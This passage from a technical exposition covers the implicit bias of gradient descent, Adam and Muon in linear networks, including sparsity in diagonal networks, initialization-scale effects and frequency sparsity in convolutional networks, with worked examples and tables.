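As with a single layer, other optimisers can favour other margins. Adam divides a running average of each weight's gradient by the square root of a running average of the squared gradient, which tends to move all weights at similar speeds. Muon sets every nonzero singular value of each layer's averaged gradient matrix to 1. Gronich and Vardi (2026) prove in *The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks* that both methods approach KKT points of the margin problem with ‖w‖ replaced by the largest absolute value of any weight for Adam, and by the largest spectral norm of any layer for Muon.

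The theorem assumes that the weights converge in direction with a positive margin. The learning rate must decay faster than t^(1/L−1), but slowly enough that its integral diverges. A rate of 1/t meets both requirements for two or more layers. The analysis uses continuous time and leaves out Adam's stability constant, a small number that prevents division by zero.

For a fully connected linear network, one can calculate what the global optima of these problems mean for β. Let M be the value of the norm. For Muon,

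‖β‖ ≤ ‖W_L‖₂ ⋯ ‖W₁‖₂ ≤ M^L,

and aligned rank-one layers attain equality. The smallest M that can produce β is therefore ‖β‖^(1/L), and minimising it gives the ℓ2 max-margin predictor. For Adam, let H be the product of the hidden widths. Each entry of β is a sum over H paths, and each path contributes at most M^L in absolute value. The largest entry can attain the bound H M^L, so the smallest possible M is (max_i |β_i|/H)^(1/L). Minimising it gives the predictor with margin 1 whose largest entry is smallest.

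The table applies this to the signed points (2, 1) and (4, 1).

| Method | Norm of the weights | Norm of β | Optimal β |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | Euclidean | Euclidean | (0.4, 0.2) |
| Muon | Largest spectral norm of a layer | Euclidean | (0.4, 0.2) |
| Adam, fast-decaying rate | Largest absolute weight | Largest absolute entry | (0.33, 0.33) |

The theorem guarantees only KKT points, but the first layer's condition leads to the same β. For Adam, whenever a_j q_i is nonzero, the first-layer weight from input i to hidden unit j must have magnitude M and the sign of a_j q_i. Multiplying by a and summing gives β_i = M (Σ_j |a_j|) sign(q_i) wherever q_i is nonzero, and no entry of β can be larger in magnitude. These are the KKT conditions for minimising the largest entry of β in magnitude, which is a convex problem. For Muon, the corresponding condition makes β parallel to q, as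 in gradient descent. But Muon's norm depends only on a layer's largest singular value, so its optima need not have rank one.

Gronich and Vardi also trained two-layer nonlinear networks on 2,048 MNIST digits with a decaying learning rate. Normalised gradient descent reached the largest Euclidean margin, and Muon reached the largest margin for its associated norm. Adam and a momentum version of sign descent reached the largest margins for the norm equal to the largest absolute weight.

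Gronich and Vardi (2026) show in *Watch Your Step* that Adam's bias depends on the learning-rate schedule. For learning rates proportional to t^α, the earlier result covers α < 1/L − 1. The behaviour is different when α > 1/L − ½, which includes a constant rate in networks with three or more layers. Between these ranges, Adam's bias toward a small largest weight remains if the gradient converges to a direction with no zero entries.

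The reason is that Adam's denominator uses a running average of squared gradients, which can shrink by at most 0.1% per step with the usual decay factor of 0.999. If the squared gradients shrink faster than this, old gradients dominate the denominator and slow the updates. For every α above 1/L − 1, the loss therefore eventually falls by a factor of about e every 2,000 steps. For α > 1/L − ½, the ratios between the denominators of different weights also become constant, at values that depend on earlier gradients. From then on, Adam behaves like gradient descent with momentum and a fixed step multiplier for each weight. It approaches KKT points for a weighted sum of squares, Σ_j c_j w_j², whose coefficients c_j depend on the training path.

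A network with one unit per hidden layer shows the effect on β. Let c₁ and c₂ be the coefficients of its two first-layer weights. On the signed points (2, 1) and (4, 1), the KKT condition gives β₁/β₂ = 2c₂/c₁. Every gradient of the first weight is between two and four times that of the second, so c₁/c₂ lies between 2 and 4. The limit of β₁/β₂ therefore lies between 0.5 and 1, depending on the initialization, whereas gradient descent always gives 2.

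Gronich and Vardi prove that, for such one-unit networks and this range of α, no fixed non-constant function of the weights can describe Adam's limits on all data sets. For deep linear networks of any width, they rule out every non-constant convex function, including all squared norms.

In practice, the stability constant eventually dominates Adam's denominator, and training should then favour the Euclidean margin. Gronich and Vardi trained three-layer ReLU networks for up to a million steps with this constant set to the common default of 10⁻⁸. The Euclidean margin increased late in training, but until the end, schedules with faster decay had larger margins relative to the largest weight.

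## Diagonal networks: how depth favours sparse predictors

In a fully connected network, R(β) depends only on the length of β. In a diagonal network, the layers never mix input coordinates, and each entry of β is the product of its own L weights:

β_i = w_{1,i} w_{2,i} ⋯ w_{L,i},

where w_{l,i} is the weight of coordinate i in layer l. Gunasekar and colleagues use these networks as a stepping stone to convolutional ones. In small cases one can also solve the equations of training exactly and compare the limit theorems with the paths that lead there.

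### A separate cost for each entry

The cheapest weights for a given β can be worked out one entry at a time. The L weights of coordinate i must multiply to β_i. By the inequality between arithmetic and geometric means, their squares add up to at least L|β_i|^(2/L), with equality when all L weights have the same magnitude. Summing over the entries gives

R(β) = L Σ_i |β_i|^(2/L).

For one layer this is the squared Euclidean norm, and for two layers it is twice the ℓ1 norm. For three or more layers the exponent is below 1. Small entries then add more to the total, relative to their size, than large ones do, so the total is smaller when β is concentrated in a few entries.

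The table shows this for one training point, x = (1, 2) with label +1, and three predictors that all have margin 1 on it. The predictor (0.2, 0.4) is the ℓ2 max-margin solution.

| Layers | R(0.2, 0.4) | R(0, 0.5) | R(1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1.20 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 3 | 2.65 | 1.89 | 3.00 |
| 10 | 15.6 | 8.7 | 10.0 |

With two or more layers, (0, 0.5) has the smallest R(β) of the three. With ten layers, even (1, 0), which relies on the weaker feature, has a smaller R(β) than the ℓ2 solution. As L grows, R(β)/L approaches the number of nonzero entries in β.

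Greater depth also changes the kind of optimisation problem. Let q be the combination of support vectors, with non-negative coefficients, that appears in the KKT conditions. For the weights of a diagonal network, these conditions make w_{l,i} equal to q_i times the product of coordinate i's weights in the other layers. Multiplying both sides by w_{l,i} gives

w_{l,i}² = q_i β_i for every layer l.

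The weights of a coordinate therefore have equal magnitudes, and wherever β_i is nonzero, q_i has the same sign as β_i and magnitude |β_i|^(2/L − 1). With two layers this exponent is zero, so |q_i| = 1.

The conditions on the weights do not constrain q_i where β_i = 0. In predictor space, the two-layer problem is to minimise the ℓ1 norm, and its KKT conditions also require |q_i| ≤ 1 at the zero entries. That problem is convex, so any β that satisfies the KKT conditions is a global optimum. With three or more layers, the penalty rises infinitely steeply as an entry leaves zero. Under Gunasekar and colleagues' definition of a stationary point, q_i can then take any value at a zero entry, so many more predictors are stationary points.

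For x = (1, 2) and three layers, there are three stationary points with margin 1. Two of them, (0, 0.5) and (1, 0), are local minima. The third, (0.8, 0.1), has the largest R on the segment between them, R ≈ 3.23. In general, a single training point with D nonzero features has one stationary point for every non-empty set of those features, or 2^D − 1 in total. Only the D stationary points that use a single feature are local minima. With ten features, there are 1,023 stationary points and ten local minima.

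When L is at least 3, R is strictly concave as long as no entry of β changes sign, so a local minimum has to be a corner of the region that meets the margin constraints. These minima are sparse because, at a corner, β has at most as many nonzero entries as there are support vectors. With two layers, at least one of the minimisers is this sparse.

### One training point at three depths

R describes the candidates for the limit, but training decides between them. Suppose that all layers start with the same positive weights. They then remain equal, and gradient flow on the exponential loss gives

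dβ_i/dt = L β_i^(2−2/L) x_i e^(−m), where m = β₁ + 2β₂ is the margin.

The factor e^(−m) is the same for both entries. It affects how fast β moves but not which path it takes.

With one layer, β₂ gains 2 for every 1 that β₁ gains. The direction tends to (1, 2)/√5 from every start.

With two layers, the equation becomes dβ_i/dt = 2β_i x_i e^(−m). The relative growth rate of β₂ is always twice that of β₁, so

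β₂/β₂(0) = (β₁/β₁(0))².

The direction therefore tends to (0, 1), the ℓ1 max-margin direction, however small β₂ is at the start.

With three layers, the exponent of β_i is 4/3, and the equation is simplest in terms of β_i^(−1/3):

d(β_i^(−1/3))/dt = −x_i e^(−m).

An entry βᵢ goes to infinity when βᵢ^(−1/3) reaches zero. This quantity falls twice as fast for β₂ as for β₁, so β₂ goes to infinity first if β₂^(−1/3) starts less than twice as high as β₁^(−1/3), which means β₁(0) < 8β₂(0). The limit direction is then (0, 1). If β₁(0) > 8β₂(0), β₁ goes to infinity first and the limit direction is (1, 0). If β₁(0) = 8β₂(0), the ratio β₁/β₂ stays constant, and the limit is the direction of the unstable stationary point (0.8, 0.1).

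If training starts from β = (0.027, 0.001), for example, β₁ goes to infinity while β₂ never exceeds 0.027, so β approaches the direction of (1, 0). The squared norm of the weights is 3.00 at (1, 0), although it would be 1.89 at (0, 0.5). No small change to the weights lowers the norm from its value at (1, 0) while keeping the margin at 1. Moving to (0.998, 0.001), for instance, keeps the margin at 1 but reduces the first entry's contribution to the squared norm by about 0.004 and increases the second's by 0.03.

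The relative growth rate of β_i is L β_i^(1−2/L) x_i e^(−m). With two layers, this rate does not depend on β_i, so the stronger feature catches up from any positive initial value. With three or more layers, the rate increases with β_i, so a weaker feature with a large enough head start stays ahead.

The weaker feature needs a smaller head start as layers are added. For L layers, the threshold for β₁(0)/β₂(0) is 2^(L/(L−2)), which is 8 for three layers, 4 for four and about 2.4 for ten. If each coordinate's starting weight is independent and uniform between 0 and 1, the network ends on the weaker feature in 25% of runs with three layers, 35% with four and 46% with ten. Extra depth strengthens the preference for a sparse predictor, but also makes the choice of features depend more on the initial weights and less on the data.

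### Counterexamples and almost all starts

The two-layer counterexample of Vardi and colleagues, described earlier, uses the same training point and has the limit (1, 0). This is consistent with the theorem of Gunasekar and colleagues for almost all starting points, which guarantees only a KKT point for the weights. The limit has q = (1, 2), so it violates only the condition |q₂| ≤ 1 of the predictor-space problem.

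For two layers, one can work out which starts lead to such a failure. Let u and v be the two layers, and let s_i = u_i + v_i and d_i = u_i − v_i, so that β_i = (s_i² − d_i²)/4. If r is the negative gradient with respect to β, gradient flow gives ds_i/dt = r_i s_i and dd_i/dt = −r_i d_i. Writing P_i for the integral of r_i up to time t, the solution is

s_i = s_i(0) e^(P_i) and d_i = d_i(0) e^(−P_i).

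For the training point (1, 2), P₂ is always twice P₁, so the second entry eventually dominates unless s₂(0) = 0. This exception occurs only if u₂ = −v₂ at the start, which has probability zero under any continuous distribution of weights. The counterexample, with u₂ = v₂ = 0, is a special case of it.

The same formulas explain the ℓ1 margin on larger data sets. Assume that the loss tends to zero, β converges in direction with a positive margin, and no s_i(0) or d_i(0) is zero. Then |β_i| is roughly proportional to e^(2|P_i|) whenever |P_i| is large. Entries of β that keep a fixed share of the norm must have |P_i| ≈ ½ log ‖β‖, and no |P_i| can exceed this by more than a constant. Dividing P by ½ log ‖β‖ therefore gives, in the limit, a vector q with q_i = ±1 at the nonzero entries of the limit direction and |q_i| ≤ 1 at the others. P is also a sum of signed data points with positive coefficients,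 and because of the exponential tail only the coefficients of support vectors grow without bound, so q is a nonnegative combination of signed support vectors. These properties of q are the KKT conditions of the ℓ1 problem, including the one missing from the conditions on the weights.

Vardi and colleagues prove a guarantee that places a condition on the limit instead of the starting weights. It covers two-layer linear networks in which some connections may be absent but no two connections share a weight. If every hidden unit has nonzero incoming weights in the limit, the limit is a global optimum of the parameter-space problem. In the proof, they multiply each hidden unit's incoming weights by its outgoing weight and show that the resulting vectors satisfy the KKT conditions for the convex problem of minimising the sum of their lengths.

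Each hidden unit of a diagonal network has one incoming weight, so the condition means that β has no zero entries. This can hold for the signed points (2, 1) and (1, 2), whose ℓ1 solution is (1/3, 1/3), but not for the single point (1, 2) or any other data set whose ℓ1 solution is sparse. Vardi and colleagues defend the condition by observing that, in practice, gradient descent often converges to networks without zero units. This supports the condition better for networks whose units have several inputs than for diagonal networks, where zero units are expected.

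With three or more layers, the guarantee fails even when no unit is zero. Vardi and colleagues take the training point (1, 1) and start every weight at 1. The two entries of β remain equal by symmetry, so the limit, scaled to margin 1, is (0.5, 0.5). With three layers, R ≈ 3.78 at this limit, whereas R = 3 at both (1, 0) and (0, 1). The limit is not a local optimum either, because (0.6, 0.4) also has margin 1 and gives R ≈ 3.76.

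This starting point is also exceptional, because when the layers start equal and positive, any difference between β₁ and β₂ grows and the network ends at one of the two optima. Vardi and colleagues acknowledge that most of their counterexamples assume a specific starting point, and they do not quantify how likely it is under random initialisation.

With the training point (1, 2) and three layers, a start well above the 8-to-1 threshold leads to a local optimum that is not global. This failure is milder, but random starts do encounter it. Small changes to the individual weights do not affect which entry goes to infinity first, so these starts fill a region of positive volume. A theorem about almost all starts could therefore guarantee at most a local optimum for networks of this depth.

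Even with two layers, some data sets have many predictor directions that maximise the ℓ1 margin, and the starting point can determine which one training reaches. For example, if the only training point is (1, 1), all non-negative predictors with the same sum have the same ℓ1 norm and the same margin. If the two layers start equal and positive, the ratio β₂/β₁ never changes, so a predictor that starts at (3, 1) converges to the direction (3, 1).

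### How far training has to go

The two-layer network with x = (1, 2) always converges to the direction (0, 1), but the loss may have to be extremely small before the network gets close. Starting from β = (1, 1), the ratio β₂/β₁ reaches 2 at a margin of 10, 4 at a margin of 36 and 8 at a margin of 136. The losses at these margins are about 5 × 10⁻⁵, 2 × 10⁻¹⁶ and 10⁻⁵⁹. Starting from β = (0.01, 0.01), the ratio is already about 22 at a margin of 10.

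The ratio depends on the margin relative to the size of the starting β, so multiplying the starting β by 100 multiplies the margin needed for any given ratio by 100. Starting from β = (1, 1), reaching a ratio of 22 therefore requires a margin of about 1,000, or a loss near 10⁻⁴³⁴.

Moroshko, Woodworth and colleagues (2020), in *Implicit Bias in Deep Linear Classification*, turn this observation into a scaling law. They give the network each input together with its negation and start all layers with the same weights, so that

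β_i = a_i^L − b_i^L,

with every a_i and b_i equal to α at the start. Here α is a single positive number, the initial scale. The predictor starts at zero whatever the value of α, and each entry can take either sign. For this start they also prove that the loss tends to zero on every separable data set.

For two layers, the equation of motion is

dβ_i/dt = 4√(β_i² + 4α⁴) r_i.

While all entries of β are much smaller than α², the square root is nearly the same for every coordinate, so the network follows the path of a single layer at a different speed and approaches the ℓ2 max-margin direction. Once an entry is much larger than α², its factor is close to 4|β_i|, and it grows at a rate roughly proportional to its size. The switch occurs when the margin is comparable to α², or α^L for a network of depth L. Since the margin is roughly log(1/ε) at training loss ε, the loss at the switch is about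 exp(−α^L).

Moroshko and colleagues prove their theorems in the limit where α goes to infinity and the loss ε at which training stops goes to zero.

| log(1/ε) compared with α^L | What the predictor minimises, at margin 1 | Stable support vectors required? |
|---|---|---|
| Much smaller | ℓ2 norm | No |
| Equal to α^L/μ for a fixed μ | Q_μ | Yes |
| Much larger | ℓ1 norm | Yes |

The penalty Q_μ comes from earlier work on regression by Woodworth and colleagues. For two layers it is the sum of q(β_i/μ) over the entries, with

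q(z) = 2 − √(4 + z²) + z arcsinh(z/2).

For small z this is close to z²/4, so a large μ gives the ℓ2 solution. For large z it grows like |z| log |z|, which is almost proportional to |z|, so a small μ gives nearly the ℓ1 solution.

Stability means that every example outside the final set of support vectors exceeds the margin by a fixed factor from early in training onwards. This is plausible if the ℓ2 and ℓ1 solutions have the same support vectors, but it fails if examples enter or leave the set late in training.

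Two established results seem to contradict each other because they take the limits in different orders. A very large initial scale makes a network behave like a linear model with fixed features, which implies an ℓ2-type bias. Training indefinitely from any finite scale leads to a KKT point of the parameter-space margin problem. The first result holds only up to a fixed training time, so the two results describe different stages of the same run.

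When a network trains on a single example, its set of support vectors cannot change, and the correspondence with Q_μ is exact at every α. With x = (1, 2) and two layers, the solution is β_i = 2α² sinh(x_i θ), where θ increases from zero during training. The ratio β₂/β₁ is therefore 2 cosh θ, which grows from 2, the value for the ℓ2 max-margin direction, to infinity. The table lists the loss at which the ratio reaches 20, calculated from this formula and its counterpart for deeper networks. At that ratio, the direction is within 3° of (0, 1).

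| α^L | 2 layers | 3 layers | 10 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4 × 10⁻³⁶ | 1 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.5 × 10⁻³ |
| 1 | 10⁻³⁵⁴ | 10⁻⁶⁹ | 10⁻²⁸ |
| 10 | 10⁻³⁵⁴³ | 10⁻⁶⁹⁰ | 10⁻²⁸³ |

Each step down the table multiplies log(1/ε) by ten, as the scaling law predicts. At a fixed α^L, deeper networks require considerably less accuracy. Moroshko and colleagues derive this advantage in general. To come within δ of the ℓ1 solution, a two-layer network needs log(1/ε) to be α² times an exponential function of 1/δ. With more layers, a polynomial in 1/δ replaces the exponential.

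The entries for three and ten layers also depend on the starting weights being equal. When they are, the feature of largest magnitude always goes to infinity first, so the network never ends on the weaker feature, which can happen when the starting weights are unequal.

For deep networks, the last row of the scaling table seems to conflict with the penalty R, which favours a small ℓ_{2/L} quasi-norm rather than a small ℓ1 norm. Moroshko and colleagues resolve this by noting that if the support vectors are stable, the ℓ1 solution must also be a stationary point of the ℓ_{2/L} problem. On many data sets it is not, so the stability condition must fail there.

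### Experiments at extreme accuracy

Moroshko and colleagues tested the theory on data sets of three points in three dimensions, where the direction of β can be plotted on a sphere. Ordinary computer arithmetic cannot represent losses such as 10⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, so their program calculated the ratio of the gradient to the loss without computing the loss itself. It did this using only differences between the products of the training points, which stay within a manageable range.

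On one data set, the ℓ2 and ℓ1 solutions differ but have the same support vectors. A two-layer network with α = 100 first moved to the ℓ2 solution, then followed the minimisers of Q_μ as μ decreased, and finally approached the ℓ1 solution. It moved visibly away from the ℓ2 solution only when the loss reached about 10⁻⁸⁷⁰⁰, and came close to the ℓ1 solution only when the loss had more than four million zeros after the decimal point. Even with α = 1, the network came close to the ℓ1 solution only at a loss of 10⁻⁴³⁴. Networks with small initial weights skipped the ℓ2 solution and moved more directly towards the ℓ1 solution.

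Moroshko and colleagues could compare depths directly on the same data set, because its solution is the same for the ℓ1, ℓ_{2/3} and ℓ_{2/10} penalties. They measured how large log(1/ε) had to be before the ℓ1 norm, at margin 1, came within 5% of its minimum. The required log(1/ε) grew in proportion to α^L at every depth they tried, including at small α, which the theorems do not cover. Deeper networks needed a smaller multiple of α^L.

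Experiments on other data sets showed the theory's limits. In one, several predictors shared the largest ℓ1 margin, and training led to the one with the smallest Euclidean norm when the initial weights were large and the one with the largest norm when they were small. In another, the support vectors changed during training, and the path moved away from the minimisers of Q_μ at about μ = 0.04. Moroshko and colleagues leave open whether a much larger α would keep the path near the minimisers.

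Three-layer networks with large initial weights began in the same way, near the ℓ2 solution and then near the path of Q_μ, before turning towards the ℓ_{2/3} solution. On one data set, small initial weights led to a local optimum instead. With ten random points in ten dimensions, the networks ended at different local optima depending on α. With four points that shared one strong feature and had weak noise in the other nine, large initial weights led to the global optimum. These few small, constructed problems show that the initial weights can affect which solution the networks reach, but not how often a poor local optimum would occur on real data.

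With small initial weights, the training loss doesn't have to fall as far to produce a sparse predictor, but early training is slower. The guaranteed rate at which the loss falls contains the factor α^(2L−2). For α = 0.1, this factor is 0.01 with two layers and 10⁻¹⁸ with ten. Moroshko and colleagues also cite a proof by Shamir that escaping the region near zero can take time exponential in the depth. They conclude that at moderate initialization scales and realistic loss values, neither the ℓ2 norm nor the sparse penalty describes the predictor well.

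### Why regression keeps a trace of the start

With a squared loss, the predictor converges to a finite solution, so the initial scale affects the final predictor as well as the training time. With a single training example x, the gradient is always a multiple of x under either loss, so regression and classification follow the same curve of predictors. Regression stops when the output equals its target. For x = (1, 2), a target of 1 and two layers starting at β = 0, the final ratio β₂/β₁ is 2.01 for α = 1, 7.0 for α = 0.1 and about 70 for α = 0.01. A classifier passes through the same predictors when its margin is 1, and its direction then continues towards (0, 1).

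In *Linear regression with overparameterized linear neural networks*, Matt and Stöger (2025) prove matching upper and lower bounds on the distance between the final predictor and the ℓ1 solution when the ℓ1 solution is unique. As α^L tends to zero, this distance shrinks in proportion to α^L for networks with three or more layers, but only in proportion to (α²)^(1−ϱ) for two-layer networks, where ϱ is a constant between 0 and 1 that depends on the data. In the example, ϱ is 1/2 and the unwanted entry β₁ is about 0.7α. In their experiments with noisy data, ϱ was close to 1, and two-layer networks approached the ℓ1 solution very slowly as α decreased.

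Step size can have an effect like that of moving the starting point. In *Implicit Bias of (Stochastic) Gradient Descent on Deep Linear Diagonal Networks*, Bartolomaeus and Rauhut (2026) show that for any depth of at least two and sufficiently small steps, gradient descent converges to the solution closest to a slightly shifted starting point. They measure closeness by a Bregman divergence, a depth-dependent replacement for squared distance. For full-batch gradient descent, their bound on the correction that defines the shift is proportional to the largest step size. They also extend the analysis to stochastic gradient descent.

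The relative sizes of the initial weights can matter even as their overall scale goes to zero. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Flow Dynamics and Implicit Bias of Diagonal Linear Networks*, prove that in this limit, regression with three or more layers minimises a weighted ℓ1 norm. Each entry's coefficient in the norm measures how long that entry takes to grow from its initial weights under a constant gradient. Their theorem excludes exactly equal layers, but for three nearly equal positive layers with starting weight u_i, the coefficient of a positive entry is roughly proportional to 1/u_i. Minimising β₁/u₁ + β₂/u₂ subject to β₁ + 2β₂ = 1 selects the first feature when u₁ > 2u₂. Since β_i(0) = u_i³, this condition means that β₁(0) is more than 8 times β₂(0), the same threshold that decides the limit direction in classification.

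## Full-width convolutional networks: sparsity in frequency

Gradient descent on diagonal networks favours predictors that use few input coordinates. A linear convolutional network whose filters are as long as the input follows the same equations, with frequencies in place of input coordinates. Gunasekar and colleagues use this correspondence to show that, under assumptions about convergence, gradient descent on such a network favours predictors with few active frequencies.

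### The architecture

The input is a sequence of D numbers, such as the brightness values along a row of pixels, with positions numbered from 0 to D − 1. Every layer except the last has a filter w of D weights, which turns the layer's input h into

(h ⋆ w)_d = (1/√D) Σ_k w_k h_{(d+k) mod D}.

Each output is a weighted sum of the inputs, and the filter shifts one position along the input for each position along the output. The "mod D" makes the sequence circular, so a filter that runs past the end continues from the beginning. For example, h = (1, 2) and w = (3, 1) give (5, 7)/√2. The factor 1/√D only simplifies later formulas.

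The last layer is fully connected. It takes the inner product of its D weights with the output of the layer below. With 100 inputs and two layers, the network has 200 weights, whereas a fully connected network with 100 hidden units has 10,100. Both networks can produce every linear predictor.

### Convolution as multiplication

The discrete Fourier transform writes a vector as a sum of waves. Its coefficients are

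β̂_d = (1/√D) Σ_p β_p e^(−2πi pd/D), for d = 0, …, D − 1.

Each coefficient β̂_d is a complex number. Its magnitude measures the strength of the wave that completes d cycles over the length of the input, and its phase gives the position of the peaks. The coefficient for d = 0 measures the constant part of β. If β is real, β̂_d and β̂_{D−d} are complex conjugates and together describe one real wave.

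The transform preserves inner products and Euclidean lengths, as a rotation does. Shifting a vector's entries around the circle multiplies each Fourier coefficient by a complex number of magnitude 1, which moves the peaks of each wave without changing its amplitude.

A convolution is a weighted sum of shifted copies of h, so it also multiplies each coefficient of h by a single number. Adding up the shifts' contributions shows that this number is the complex conjugate of ŵ_d. In the example above, ĥ = (3, −1)/√2 and ŵ = (4, 2)/√2. Their entrywise product is (6, −1), which is the transform of (5, 7)/√2.

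Applying this rule to each layer in turn gives

β̂_d = ŵ_{1,d} ŵ_{2,d} ⋯ ŵ_{L,d}.

This is the formula for a diagonal network with complex weights and frequencies in place of input coordinates. Gunasekar and colleagues prove that the training steps correspond as well. Transforming the weights after a gradient step gives the same result as transforming them first and then taking the step in the diagonal network. This holds because gradient descent takes equivalent steps in any rotated coordinate system. Adam does not, since it rescales each weight separately, so the training steps do not correspond under Adam.

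### The induced penalty in frequency

The L coefficients at frequency d must multiply to β̂_d, so their squared magnitudes add up to at least L|β̂_d|^(2/L), just as in a diagonal network. The transform preserves the sum of squared weights, and therefore

R(β) = L Σ_d |β̂_d|^(2/L).

The layers attain this value when each has magnitude |β̂_d|^(1/L) at frequency d and one layer contains the whole phase. The filters are then real because conjugate pairs of coefficients remain conjugate.

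The table compares three predictors of length 1 for D = 4.

| Predictor | Magnitudes of Fourier coefficients | R, convolutional, 2 layers | R, convolutional, 3 layers | R, diagonal, 2 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5) | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 2.00 | 3.00 | 4.00 |
| (0.71, 0, −0.71, 0) | 0, 0.71, 0, 0.71 | 2.83 | 4.76 | 2.83 |
| (1, 0, 0, 0) | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 4.00 | 7.56 | 2.00 |

Among predictors of the same Euclidean norm, a spike (a predictor with a single nonzero entry) has the smallest R in the diagonal network but the largest in the convolutional ones, because it contains every frequency equally. With two layers and an input of length D, its R is √D times that of a constant vector of the same norm. Shifting a predictor along the input does not change its R in a convolutional network, since the shift changes only the phases of its Fourier coefficients.

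### The two theorems

Theorem 2 of Gunasekar and colleagues covers two-layer networks, with one convolution followed by the output layer, trained on the exponential loss. It holds for almost all separable data sets and almost all initial weights. Like the theorem for fully connected networks, it assumes that the loss tends to zero, that the weights converge in direction to a separator with positive margin, and that the gradients with respect to β converge in direction. It also assumes that the phase of every Fourier coefficient of β converges.

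The direction of β then tends to that of the solution of

minimise Σ_d |β̂_d| subject to y_n⟨β, x_n⟩ ≥ 1 for every n.

The step sizes must also stay below a bound that depends on the local Lipschitz constant. The proof uses this bound to keep the Fourier coefficients of the weights from becoming exactly zero.

At frequencies where the limit of β/‖β‖ has a nonzero Fourier coefficient, the phase converges automatically. At other frequencies, the coefficient of β could keep rotating in the complex plane while becoming negligible relative to ‖β‖. The condition on the phases rules this out.

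Under the same conditions, Theorem 2a shows that for every depth L, the limit direction is that of a stationary point of the problem with Σ_d |β̂_d| replaced by the ℓp penalty on β̂, where p = 2/L. The problem is convex for two layers, so Theorem 2 can guarantee a global optimum, but for three or more layers it is nonconvex and Theorem 2a guarantees only a stationary point.

### A worked example

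Take D = 2 and a single training point x = (1, 2) with label +1. With two inputs there are only two frequencies, and the transform takes the sum and the difference of the entries:

β̂ = (β₁ + β₂, β₁ − β₂)/√2.

The training point has x̂ = (3, −1)/√2. The sum of its coordinates is three times as large as their difference, so a predictor limited to one frequency should use the sum. The solution of the two-layer problem is β̂ = (√2/3, 0), or β = (1/3, 1/3). The two-layer convolutional network therefore approaches the direction (1, 1)/√2, whereas a single layer approaches (1, 2)/√5 and a two-layer diagonal network approaches (0, 1).

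The normalised ℓ2 margin is √5 ≈ 2.24 in the direction (1, 2)/√5 and 3/√2 ≈ 2.12 in the direction (1, 1)/√2. The convolutional network's predictor has one active frequency, and its Euclidean margin is about 5% below the maximum.

The next table lists R for four predictors with margin 1 on this point.

| Predictor | 1 layer | 2 layers | 3 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.2, 0.4) | 0.20 | 1.13 | 2.51 |
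| (0, 0.5) | 0.25 | 1.41 | 3.00 |
| (0.33, 0.33) | 0.22 | 0.94 | 1.82 |
| (−1, 1) | 2.00 | 2.83 | 3.78 |

The predictor (−1, 1) uses only the difference, the weaker of the two frequencies, and has the largest R at every depth. A three-layer network can still converge to its direction. Suppose all three layers start at (−0.28, 0.42), whose Fourier coefficients are about (0.1, −0.5). Under gradient flow, the difference coefficient of β goes to infinity while the sum coefficient never exceeds 0.016. The limit direction (−1, 1)/√2 has a normalised margin of only 0.71.

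### Why inactive frequencies are harder to control

The first-order conditions explain how (−1, 1) can be a limit with three layers, although for almost every starting point, gradient descent with two layers does not converge to it. The conditions are the same as for diagonal networks, except that they apply to the Fourier coefficients of q instead of its entries, where q is the combination of support vectors in the KKT conditions. At active frequencies, q̂_d has the phase of β̂_d and the magnitude |β̂_d|^(2/L − 1).

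With three or more layers, the exponent p = 2/L is below 1 and the penalty has infinite slope at zero. The first-order conditions therefore hold at every inactive frequency, whatever the value of q̂_d there, and (−1, 1) is a stationary point.

With two layers, the conditions in predictor space also require |q̂_d| ≤ 1 at inactive frequencies. The predictor (−1, 1) violates this requirement because |q̂₁| = 1 at its active frequency, which makes |q̂₀| = 3 at the inactive one.

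The KKT conditions for the weights do not supply this inequality, so Gunasekar and colleagues derive it from the training dynamics. Let r be the negative gradient with respect to β and suppose that the phase of r̂_d has settled at φ. Under gradient flow, the combination

s_d = e^(−iφ) ŵ_{1,d} + (complex conjugate of ŵ_{2,d})

then grows at the rate |r̂_d| s_d. If an inactive frequency had a larger |q̂_d| than an active one, its s_d would eventually outgrow that of the active frequency by an unlimited factor. It would then dominate the predictor, which contradicts its being inactive.

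The phase of r̂_d only approaches φ, which adds an error term to the equation. The proof uses the assumption about the phases of β̂ to show that this error is negligible compared with s_d. It also assumes without proof that |β̂_d| goes to infinity at inactive frequencies. Convergence in direction does not guarantee this, because a coefficient can become negligible relative to ‖β‖ without growing.

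The restriction to almost all initial weights is necessary. If the two layers start at (1, −1) and (−1, 1), the entries of each layer sum to zero, so both zero-frequency coefficients are zero. The gradient for that frequency then vanishes, and the network ends in the direction (−1, 1)/√2. This is the Fourier counterpart of an example by Vardi and colleagues for two-layer diagonal networks, in which both weights of the better feature start at zero.

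### A common framework for linear networks

Yun, Krishnan and Mobahi (2020), in *A Unifying View on Implicit Bias in Training Linear Neural Networks*, treat these architectures together and replace some of the convergence assumptions with conditions on the initial weights. They collect the weights of layer l into a vector v_l and write the output as

f(x) = Σ M(x)[j₁, …, j_L] · v₁[j₁] ⋯ v_L[j_L],

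where the sum runs over all combinations of indices. The data tensor M(x) is an array with L dimensions whose entries depend linearly on x. The architecture determines how the inputs are arranged in it. For two layers the tensor is a matrix and f(x) = v₁ᵀM(x)v₂. A diagonal network has the entries of x on the diagonal of M(x) and zeros elsewhere. In a convolutional network each row contains the input shifted by one more position, so x = (1, 2) gives the matrix with rows (1, 2) and (2, 1).

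Their first theorem assumes that the loss falls below 1 and that the gradient with respect to β converges in direction. Each layer's weights then converge in direction to singular vectors of the data tensor, evaluated at the limit direction of the negative gradient. This leaves several candidates for the weights' limit directions. For example, the matrix with rows (1, 2) and (2, 1) has singular vectors along (1, 1) and (1, −1), with singular values 3 and 1. These singular vectors correspond to the two single-frequency predictors of the worked example.

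To choose between the candidates, Yun and colleagues consider only orthogonally decomposable networks. For two layers, this means that the singular vectors of M(x) are the same for every input, and only the singular values change. These values are given by Sx for a fixed matrix S, and may be negative or complex. For deeper networks, M(x) must be a similar sum of products of fixed orthonormal vectors. A diagonal network satisfies the condition with S equal to the identity matrix, and a full-width convolutional network satisfies it with S proportional to the Fourier transform. A fully connected network does not satisfy it, because its singular vectors contain x. They treat that case separately and recover the ℓ2 result.

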